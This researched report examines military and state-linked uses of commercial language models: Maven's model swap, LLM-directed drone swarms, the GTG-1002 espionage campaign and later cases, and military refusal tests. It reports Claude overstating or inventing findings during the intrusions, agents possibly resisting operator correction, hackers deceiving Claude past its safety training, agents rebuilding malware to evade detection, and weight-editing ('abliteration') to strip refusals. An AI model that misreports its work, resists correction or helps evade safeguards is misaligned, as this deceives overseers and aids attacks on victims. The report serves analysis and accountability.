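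The new model also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". But each model mostly needs approval only once, so after several models have it, switching between them should be faster.

Users also have to adapt to the new model. People who worked with Claude for months learned which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worries that in the early stages they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Even if the new model is more accurate on average, more errors could therefore go uncaught for a while.

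Air Force Times reports that developers were frustrated that they might lose agents they had created to sift through data, and that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, hoping for a settlement. Reluctance and legal uncertainty, more than technical difficulty, may therefore explain part of the seven months from February to the deadline.

### An experiment without measurements

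The effect of replacing Claude in Maven is hard to isolate because other things changed too. Between January and September 2026, Maven's users roughly doubled and the war in Iran passed through different stages. Palantir probably also changed prompts and workflows along with the model. No public test compares Maven's speed or accuracy before and after the replacement.

Michael's claim that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude is not a substitute for a test, because he was a leading party to the dispute and did not say which version of Claude they were comparing with the newer ChatGPT. An anonymous contractor's opinion is not a substitute either. In March the contractor told Reuters nearly the opposite, that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

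The department could test both models on several hundred past questions from its own records whose answers analysts have since confirmed, giving each model the same retrieved documents for each question. The new model should run once with the old prompts and once with prompts written for it. Suppose Claude answered 90% correctly, and the new model answered 75% correctly with Claude's prompts and 88% with its own. Of the initial 15-point drop, 13 points would come from prompts that did not suit the new model, and 2 would remain after engineers rewrote them.

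The closest public evidence of what Claude itself contributed comes from places where staff had to work without it. One official told Reuters that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools such as Excel. Staff still had the data and could still do the work, so Claude had mainly saved labour on these tasks. This is one official's account, and it does not cover tasks that staff may have stopped doing.

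The replacement is good evidence that the Pentagon did not need Anthropic's weights in particular. It is much weaker evidence that the base model matters little, because the substitutes were also leading commercial models, and three suppliers might each be able to do a job that a much weaker model could not. In March, Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts on its own, and said that it had no connection to weapon commands. A successful change of model in that role does not show that a change would work as well for an agent that has to make a long series of decisions.

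### Replacing closed models with open ones

The Pentagon lost one leading supplier but could turn to several others. A military that lost access to all the leading closed models would probably use open-weight models, which it can download and run on its own servers. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities.

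If open models lag closed ones by four months, they would have matched the best closed model of 27 February by late June, or by late September if the lag is seven months. Late September is around the Pentagon's final deadline, so an army that waited for open models to catch up might have waited no longer than the Pentagon took to change suppliers. It would still need time to connect and test the open model, and closed models would have improved in the meantime. But if February's models were good enough for summarising intelligence reports, an open model that equals them should be too.

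Both estimates are averages over tests that may not resemble military work. An army also needs enough computing hardware to run a large model on a classified network. But no supplier can then withdraw the model, which removes one of the risks that alarmed Michael after the Venezuela raid.

The lag matters more when a system has to complete many steps in a row. Suppose the best closed model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and an open substitute 92%. Users might hardly notice the difference on single questions, but over six independent steps the closed model succeeds 74% of the time and the open one 61%.

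## Language models that direct drones and counter-drone systems

Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as having no connection to weapon commands, but other projects link language models to drones or counter-drone systems. The model usually turns a person's order into tasks. Conventional autopilots, image-recognition models and fire-control software, which aims and fires weapons, then carry out those tasks.

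### A search order, step by step

The work is divided this way partly because language models are slow. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres while a model takes three seconds to reply. That delay hardly matters for choosing which road to search, but an autopilot has to correct for gusts many times a second. A large model also needs more computing power than a small drone can carry, so it would normally run at a command post or on a bigger vehicle.

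Suppose that after the flood in the bridge example, the officer says: "Search the road from Mill Bridge to Station Bridge for stranded vehicles, keep away from the village, and report by six." A speech-recognition model turns the speech into text. The language model turns the text into a tool call, like the earlier requests to the route planner, that specifies an action, an area, an object to look for, a restriction and a deadline. Ordinary code checks whether this officer may give tasks to these drones and whether the drones may fly in that area. Planning software picks two drones with enough battery, and their autopilots fly the route. An image model labels vehicles in the video, and the language model writes a short report from the results.

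| Step | Usual component | An error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Speech-recognition model | "Mill Bridge" becomes "Hill Bridge", which also exists |
| Text to task | Language model | The task omits the village restriction |
| Permission check | Ordinary code | The code approves a permitted task that nobody ordered |
| Choice of drones | Planning software | A drone without a night camera gets a night search |
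| Flight | Autopilot | The drone drifts and misses part of the road |
| Spotting vehicles | Image model | The model misses a car under trees |
| Status report | Language model | "Road clear", when the drones searched only half of it |

A permission check blocks forbidden tasks, but it does not test whether a permitted task is the one the officer meant. If the drones are allowed to fly over both Mill Bridge and Hill Bridge and the officer meant Mill Bridge, the check will still pass a task that sends them to Hill Bridge.

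Missing details cause a related problem. The officer did not say whether "six" meant morning or evening. If the task format requires an exact time, the model may fill in 06:00, and the rest of the software will treat that guess as part of the order. Engineers can reduce the risk by letting the model leave a field blank, having the scaffold ask the officer about it, and showing the finished task on a map before launch. But each question takes time, and officers give orders by voice largely to save time.

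### Three projects

The public evidence covers a contest, a company's demonstration and a commercial partnership.

| | Swarm contest | Scout AI's Fury | Anduril and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An open OpenAI model in at least two bids | The company's own "foundation model", of unstated origin | OpenAI models |
| Weights changed? | Unclear | Probably | Planned |
| Main evidence | A bid document and anonymous sources | The company's video and press releases | The companies' announcement |
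| Status | Prototype contest | Demonstration | Anduril's software selected for military use, OpenAI's part in it unconfirmed |

### The Pentagon's swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) names the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) as partners. DAWG belongs to US Special Operations Command and partly continues Replicator, a Biden-era programme to produce thousands of single-use drones, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

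Each drone or robot boat may currently need a specially trained pilot. The Pentagon wants any service member to be able to direct a mixed formation in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The organisers of the prize competition planned increasingly difficult stages over six months, with companies working beside military operators. Companies that failed a stage would drop out, and successful ones could move straight to contracts for wider use.

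OpenAI's logo appeared on at least two of the successful bids in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition, though the company did not enter a bid itself. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that two existing partners had chosen to include OpenAI's open-source model. One of those bids divided the work among four companies. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, led the bid and would supply the interface and some digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the system, and Noda AI would supply the orchestration software that controls the drones.

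The sources disagree about OpenAI's role in that work. Two people familiar with the plans said its technology would only translate a commander's voice into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. But a diagram in the bid puts OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines, and lists its function as "command-and-control". The diagram may be imprecise marketing, or the two people may have described the role OpenAI preferred. OpenAI had not settled its arrangements with the companies when the report appeared in February, so its role could also have changed.

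It is also unclear whether the weights were unmodified. OpenAI planned to supply only the open model and perhaps some help installing it. Applied Intuition and its partners could use the model as it was or fine-tune it on military phrases and vehicle names. OpenAI said it would ensure that any use followed its policies, which is harder to do when the model runs on other people's hardware.

Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI bid directly, as did Google, which was among the successful bidders until it told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records that refer to an internal ethics review before the decision. Google's exit shows that at least one large AI developer found the work contentious. The January announcement and the February reports describe what companies planned to build but don't include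 evidence of how well it performed.

### Scout AI's strike demonstration

Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, went beyond translating orders. In a February 2026 video, its Fury software directed a ground vehicle and several drones. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes them as destroying their target.

In Scout AI's (2026) account, a commander stated a goal, and Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for approval. Fury then gave each vehicle its task in ordinary language and monitored the vehicles' video and position data. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps. The mission ended with a damage assessment.

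The vehicles kept their own flight and driving software when Fury directed them. Scout AI says its orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and list of available commands, then writes instructions in the format that vehicle accepts. If this works as described, it is a good example of conversion by connection, because engineers could add a new type of drone by supplying its manual instead of retraining the model. The model's ability to read the manual and write valid instructions would still come from its weights. Relying on manuals also creates new opportunities for error, such as giving a height in metres when the drone expects feet.

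The base model is hard to identify because Scout AI uses the name Fury both for planning missions for several autonomous air and ground vehicles and for controlling a robot directly. When the company announced its first funding in 2025, it presented Fury as a vision-language-action model that issues motor commands in real time, according to Defense One (2025). Flaherty's *Swarm control* explains that such a model takes in a written instruction and video of a robot's surroundings, and directly outputs commands for the robot.

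Scout AI says that it trains Fury, so at least some of the weights in its products are probably specific to military robots. A company can build its own "foundation model" from scratch or by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model, and Scout AI does not specify which it did. Its releases also do not show whether the planner in the video ran on the same weights as the model that issues motor commands. Fury is therefore weak evidence of what an unmodified commercial model can do.

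The company's two accounts of human control also differ. The February release mentions the commander's approval of the plan and a person who supervised throughout, but not a separate approval for the strike. In April, Scout AI (2026) called the same kind of demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Both descriptions can be accurate if the commander approved the plan once and the software then carried it out. In that case, the commander agreed to the strike before any drone had found the vehicle, and nobody had to confirm that it was the right one.

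Scout AI filmed the test and published the results. It says it used real hardware without scripted control, but it names no independent observer and does not give the number of attempts. A system that succeeds half the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, so a video of one success is poor evidence of reliability. The company booked $11 million in War Department contracts in its first year. The contracts show official interest, but not that any unit uses Fury in operations.

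### Anduril, OpenAI and defence against drones

Anduril makes drones, sentry towers and interceptors, and connects them through a software platform called Lattice. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve defences against uncrewed aircraft. An OpenAI spokesperson said the agreement covered no other use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*.

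Anduril and OpenAI planned to modify the weights of OpenAI's models. The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), says that the models "will be trained on" Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) also describes the project as training the models on that data. The announcement mentions GPT-4o and o1 as examples of OpenAI's models but does not specify which ones Anduril would use.

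The companies said they would explore how the models could combine urgent data and reduce human operators' work. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) summarises the aim as helping operators assess threats faster and more accurately. Anduril already had software for the other steps, none of which requires a language model. In a demonstration around the time of the deal, a sentry tower recognised an approaching truck, and Lattice prompted the operator to choose whether to send a drone to watch it. The operator clicked once, and the drone flew itself towards the truck.

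Language model summaries could matter a lot if they help operators assess drones faster. If ten attack drones appear 5 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, they arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to assess each one can deal with five, but could deal with all ten if an accurate summary halved that time. A wrong summary could cause the operator to ignore an attacker or shoot down a friendly aircraft. The summary also has to improve on ordinary tracking software, which can already display speed, height and direction without a language model's delay.

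Anduril's counter-drone business has since grown. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) reports that the company won an Army competition for fire-control software in October 2025. In March 2026, a Pentagon task force on counter-drone defence chose Lattice as its common command system under an $87 million order. PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026), which quotes the Pentagon's release, reports that Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones in the early days of the war and that one attack in Kuwait killed six American troops. The task force wanted a system to which it could quickly add new sensors and countermeasures.

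These awards are good evidence that the military values Lattice, but not that an OpenAI model contributed to it, because both were for Anduril's own software and Lattice worked before the partnership. Lattice could be using a language model to summarise alerts, or the companies may never have put one into use.

### Misread orders, refusals and lost links

Scout AI's releases and the contest's launch announcement contain no error rates, so the size of the risk is uncertain. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) say a "waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas an agent that uses a language model can. Such an agent may also resist an operator's correction. The comparison is a little unfair, since a waypoint-following drone will still fly to the wrong place if a person types the wrong waypoint. A fair test would compare how often drones are sent to the wrong place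 by people using menus and by people giving spoken orders.

Even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over many orders. If a model translates 98% of orders correctly, a unit gives 50 orders a day, and the errors are independent, the chance of a day without a mistranslation is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If officers check each task on a map and catch half of the errors, the chance of a day without an uncaught mistranslation is about 60%. An orchestrator's errors can also do more harm than a pilot's, because it could send twenty drones to the wrong road when a pilot who mishears an order would send only one.

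A model may also refuse an order. Defense One reports that Saltsman, who develops military models, co-wrote a paper which found that agents based on the best-known language models rejected military commanders' orders about 98% of the time. That figure cannot apply to military requests in general, because the military used Claude to sift through intelligence reports during the Iran campaign. It probably depends heavily on which orders the researchers chose, and Saltsman benefits commercially if armies think they need a specialised model. Refusals are easy to notice, unlike a misread order that produces a valid task. They also give an army a reason to fine-tune a model, since models learn to refuse mainly through training.

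If the language model runs at a command post and an opponent jams the link, each drone has to follow a preset rule, such as finishing its last task or flying home. Finishing the last task is usually harmless if it is a search, but a drone following that rule could also carry out an attack that the commander cancelled after the link failed.

A model on the vehicle could replan when the communications link is down, but it would have to be smaller, and it still could not receive an order to cancel. Scout AI says Fury can work with poor communications and on equipment near the fighting. Its release gives no measurements of how performance changes when the link is weak or the computer is small.

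### Is translating orders harmless?

Several people familiar with the swarm contest thought it critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep humans in the loop, according to DroneDJ (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The argument for this limit is that other software flies the drones and fires the weapons, so a translator cannot do much damage. Similarly, OpenAI says its contract for classified work rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, though legal definitions of that term differ.

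The argument works for a narrow enough design. If the scaffold accepts only six kinds of task and none releases a weapon, a mistranslation cannot cause one to be fired. A drop-down menu could do the same job more slowly, and it would be odd to say the menu contained the military capability.

Describing the model as a translator is much less convincing when the orders are general. "Search the road from Mill Bridge to Station Bridge" leaves little to interpret, but "Make the road safe by dawn" could mean marking debris, turning back drivers or attacking a vehicle parked nearby, and software that converts the order into tasks has to pick one. The contest calls for general orders. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs DAWG, wants commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without "programming behaviors". In Applied Intuition's bid, Noda's software might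 work out the behaviour from rules that engineers wrote, in which case OpenAI's model would be close to a translator. If Noda's software instead uses the language model to work out the behaviour, the model is planning the mission.

Separate fire-control software can work correctly and still accept a request for the wrong target. It can calculate whether a shot would hit a vehicle, but it generally can't tell whether the officer meant that vehicle or the one behind it. Even a search order can affect who is attacked later, because drones find targets only where someone sends them to look.

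Human approval helps if it comes at the right point. Donovan says that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. This is a weaker requirement than approval, since a person can understand a strike without being asked to confirm it. Designers could require new approval whenever a task changes from searching to attacking, with the drone's current picture on the screen. That would slow down the software's autonomous reaction to a sighting, which Scout AI presents as an advantage.

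Imagining each system without its language model gives a rough idea of how much the model contributes. Without OpenAI's model, Anduril's sensors, Lattice and interceptors could still detect drones and shoot them down, but the operator would have more work. The swarm in Applied Intuition's bid could still fly, but its users would need menus and more training. Fury's vehicles could also fly, but people or other software would have to write the plan, assign the drones and respond when one found the target. The model therefore seems to contribute most in Fury, whose maker says it trains its own model.

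## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a hacking group had been using Claude, without Anthropic's consent, to spy on companies and governments. In the earlier cases, the developers knew that armed forces wanted to use their models. Anthropic announced the campaign on 13 November and named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency outside the armed forces. If Anthropic is right, the campaign was a state operation but not necessarily a military one.

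Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four and reports that, according to Anthropic, none was against the US government. Some coverage confuses targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, gives 30 as the number of organisations breached.

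### A commercial agent with ordinary tools

The hackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, and connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security firms use to test their clients' networks. Anthropic found that the group had put most of its development work into connecting these programs rather than inventing new attacks.

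| What the operation needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Human operators |
| Programs for examining networks | Mostly open-source tools |
| Record of progress over several days | Scaffold |
| Interpreting results, writing code, choosing the next request | Claude's weights |
| Sorting stolen data by its intelligence value | Claude's weights |
| Approval to break in, use stolen passwords and take data | Human operators |

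The evidence that the weights were unmodified is better here than in most of the military cases. The hackers used Claude through customer accounts, so they never needed a copy of the weights. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath that the hackers had not compromised Claude's code or broken into the company. His testimony appears in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and the hackers got past that training without retraining the model, by deceiving it.

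Other software did much of the specialised work, as the route planner did in the bridge example, but Claude also wrote its own code to exploit weaknesses it found.

### What the 80–90% figure counts

Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. Its shorter summary of the case puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

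Anthropic says people did 10–20% of the work in the whole campaign, but it is unclear how it measured work. The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, people did about 3–5% of the work by time, far less than 10–20%. Graham's written testimony describes the figure as a share of tasks, which would explain the difference, but a task can be anything from reading one reply to searching a database.

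The figure also leaves out the work of building the scaffold, which Klein described to CyberScoop as the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Suppose the group spent 600 hours on it, and each target then needed work that would take a person 100 hours, of which Claude did 85. Claude would have done 39% of all the work with 5 targets, 71% with 30 and 83% with 300. Anthropic's figure is therefore a better guide to the human effort needed for each extra target than to the human effort the whole operation took.

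The speed of the requests is weaker evidence of Claude's autonomy than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic first claimed thousands of requests per second in its summary, then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which could be a thousand times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person to have typed each request, but an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. The rate therefore shows that the operation was automated, but not how much judgement Claude exercised.

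According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported access to internal systems it had not entered. The operators therefore had to check its results, which reduced the labour they saved. If checking a finding takes ten minutes and half of the findings are false, operators spend an average of 20 minutes checking for each real one. Anthropic has not published the actual error rate.

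### How Anthropic noticed

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The company runs classifiers, which are models trained to flag suspicious use, and YARA rules, which search for patterns that analysts have linked to malicious software. After one of these systems raised an alert, people began to investigate. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Some accounts could therefore have stayed active for more than three weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity.

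Anthropic could investigate in such detail because everything Claude read or wrote passed through its service. A single request often looks like legitimate security testing, so the pattern over time was more revealing. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Claude read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. It also kept notes on the progress of each intrusion, which helped the hackers resume work after a break and would have been as useful to an investigator.

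The accounts also contained clues about who the users were. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. This is weak evidence on its own, because many people who keep Chinese office hours don't work for the state. Klein also cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, but said he could not disclose everything. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the issue to smear China. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check the attribution.

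If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier would have had these records. Victims might still have discovered the intrusions, because they keep logs of their own networks and many security products recognise the common tools. But each victim would have seen only the attack on itself, and would have struggled to tell whether a language model or an ordinary script had carried it out. Quite possibly, nobody would have connected the roughly 30 attempts, most of which failed.

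Anthropic saw only part of the operation. It cannot see what the group may have done with other companies' models, and it found evidence that the hackers gave other teams their access to some networks. Those teams would not appear in Anthropic's records unless they also used Claude.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose supplier was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham testified that the group had invested significant resources in avoiding detection, which counts against her suggestion. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked better than the alternatives and the group was willing to lose some accounts, though there is no direct evidence for that either.

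### Criticism of the evidence

Many security researchers doubted the announcement. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers that other organisations can look for in their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and could already be detected. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That probably helped those organisations defend themselves, but it did not let independent researchers verify the announcement.

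Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for details that the report lacks. She asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to intervene. These are the right questions for judging the 80–90% figure. Anthropic would have to publish something like a comparison of the same operation with and without Claude to answer them, or at least a count of tasks and corrections.

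Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the autonomy claim altogether. He said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that he could not believe attackers get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". But others had achieved something similar. CyberScoop reports that New York University researchers used a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. He said 82% of the agent's findings were valid. These experiments make Anthropic's account more believable, though they do not confirm what GTG-1002 did.

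Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Four of 30 attempts succeeded, or 13%, and there is no figure for how many a conventional team would have managed against the same targets. But even with a low success rate, automation can help an attacker by reducing the number of people needed. Graham estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. If ten people without Claude would have broken into eight of the 30 organisations, that would be 0.8 intrusions per person, compared with four for the single operator. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using Claude because it leaves out the people who built the scaffold.

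Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and a report that Claude was used for powerful hacking also advertises Claude. Those are reasons to want outside confirmation, but they are not evidence that the campaign did not happen.

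Anthropic's summary called the campaign the first large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but its staff have since described the case more cautiously. Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Graham told Congress that it used no fundamentally new techniques and that the models still needed human approval at several points. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), a statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security, calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published evidence better than Anthropic's summary does.

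### State-linked cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all of the hacking cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Two of these cases resemble GTG-1002.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, according to Anthropic | Chinese state-sponsored group | Russian state-linked group | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha |
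| Organisations targeted | About 30 | More than 20 | About 50 |
| Reported results | A handful of intrusions | Email from at least eight organisations, drone technology | Data or access from three organisations |
| What people did | Chose targets, approved key steps | Chose each target, adjusted the workflows | Built the system, took part in intrusions |

GTG-20006 is the stronger of the two cases and the closer to military intelligence. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The hackers scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. Claude helped run the phishing, carried out parts of the intrusions and sorted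 hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to detect the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

Some outside evidence supports this account. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which targeted guests on hotel wifi. According to Anthropic, Microsoft's report covers the method of theft but not Claude's part in it. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, which addresses Beaumont's main complaint about its earlier report. Defenders can now look for the malware, but only Anthropic's records can show how much of the work Claude did.

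The link to a state is less certain for GTG-10007. Two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Thirteen of the group's agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including US military documents, that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. But the group aimed most of its hands-on intrusions at victims inside China, which is odd for a team that spies on foreign countries. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that a government ordered it. The group also used Claude to find several previously unknown weaknesses in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Graham had reported no such discoveries in the 2025 campaign.

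If two more groups used ordinary Claude models to run large parts of their spying, the central claim of November 2025, that GTG-1002 did so, is more likely to be true. Other companies also saw state-linked hackers use language models in 2025, though for narrower jobs. The Wall Street Journal reports that the security firm Volexity found Chinese-backed hackers using them to choose targets, craft phishing emails and write malware, and that Google found Russian-linked hackers using one to generate instructions for malware during an attack on Ukraine.

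The later evidence adds little support for the more precise claims. It includes no new measurement of the 80–90% figure, and Anthropic now attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Press coverage such as Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeats the company's findings without independently testing them. Anthropic also accepts in the new report that autonomy and harm are separate matters, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it describes.

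Building the scaffold has become easier since 2025. Anthropic reports that free, publicly available software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. In the earlier example, cutting the 600 hours to 60 would raise Claude's share of the work on five targets from 39% to 76%, with no change to the model.

Anthropic chose these operations as the most notable cases it had found, so they are not a representative sample. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises a broader Anthropic review of 832 accounts, in which 67.3% used AI to write malware and only 6.5% used it to help them move through networks they had already broken into. Most of these users seem to have wanted help with programming more than an AI that could hack autonomously.

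Anthropic may also be getting worse at recognising who is using its models. Some of the criminals in the 2026 report used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared under those customers' names. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the real owners. A state group that did the same would be harder to identify by the hours it works. Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated groups may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models. Hackers who run such a model themselves can also modify it to remove its restrictions.

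## Military users who change the weights

Connecting a commercial model to data and tools does not give armed forces everything they want, so they and their suppliers also change models' weights. The main reasons are that commercial models refuse some military questions, may not know specialist language, cannot interpret unusual sensor data, and are often too large for equipment that has to work without a network.

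### Claude Gov

Claude appears in more of these cases than any other model, and the version on classified networks may not have been the commercial one. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a "custom set" of models available only to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic says these models refuse less often when given classified material, better understand intelligence and defence documents, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better interpret complex cybersecurity data.

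Anthropic has not published how it made the models or any scores for the four improvements. It says it built them from customers' feedback and gave them the same safety tests as its other models. "Custom" could mean further training, or it could mean the same weights with a different standing prompt or looser filters. The claim about languages is the best sign of further training, because a prompt can hardly teach a model a dialect it barely knows.

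The company's later statements do not make clear whether it changed the model's weights. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to provide custom models for national security. According to Sriram, Anthropic said in its lawsuit against the government that it had developed a specialised version of Claude and loosened many of its standard restrictions. Some of those restrictions were contract terms, which a company can change without changing the model.

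Anthropic probably did not train Claude Gov on classified government data. Until March 2026 the Pentagon had allowed language models to be used on classified data but not trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. If that is right, Claude Gov's better handling of classified documents came from training on other material or from different settings.

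Claude Gov's weights therefore probably differ from commercial Claude's, but no public document confirms this. Nobody has identified the version of Claude in Maven either, so the Iran campaign is not a clear example of what an army can do with an unmodified commercial model.

### Refusals

A refusal can come from the model or from software around it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the weights store that learned behavior. Many developers also run classifiers that block requests or replies. TechInformed reports that OpenAI kept control of its classifiers under its agreement with the Pentagon and can update them. A company can loosen such classifiers without changing the base model.

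The most detailed public measurements of how language models refuse military questions come from EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that sells military models and therefore benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 31 general models and three of the company's own. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common but that a model was likely to refuse. Software sorted the replies into answers, refusals, vague deflections, blanks and admissions of ignorance.

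| Model | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% |

The median general model answered about 29% of the questions. The paper appears to be the source of the 98% rejection rate for commanders' orders reported in Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*. But the paper tested chat models with questions, not agents with orders, and its highest refusal rate on the veterans' questions, 98.2%, came from one small Amazon model.

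The last two rows are the most useful evidence on fine-tuning. EdgeRunner had trained its 20B model on 1.6 million military records, but the model answered no more of the questions than the one it started from. A model's military knowledge is separate from its willingness to discuss it, so an army that fine-tunes a model on its manuals should not expect it to stop refusing.

To remove the model's refusals, the company used a technique called abliteration. Software compares the model's internal activity on prompts labelled harmful with its activity on harmless ones, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. Up to a point, stronger edits reduced refusals further, but also made the model worse at its work.

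| Strength of the edit | Questions answered | Average change in military test scores |
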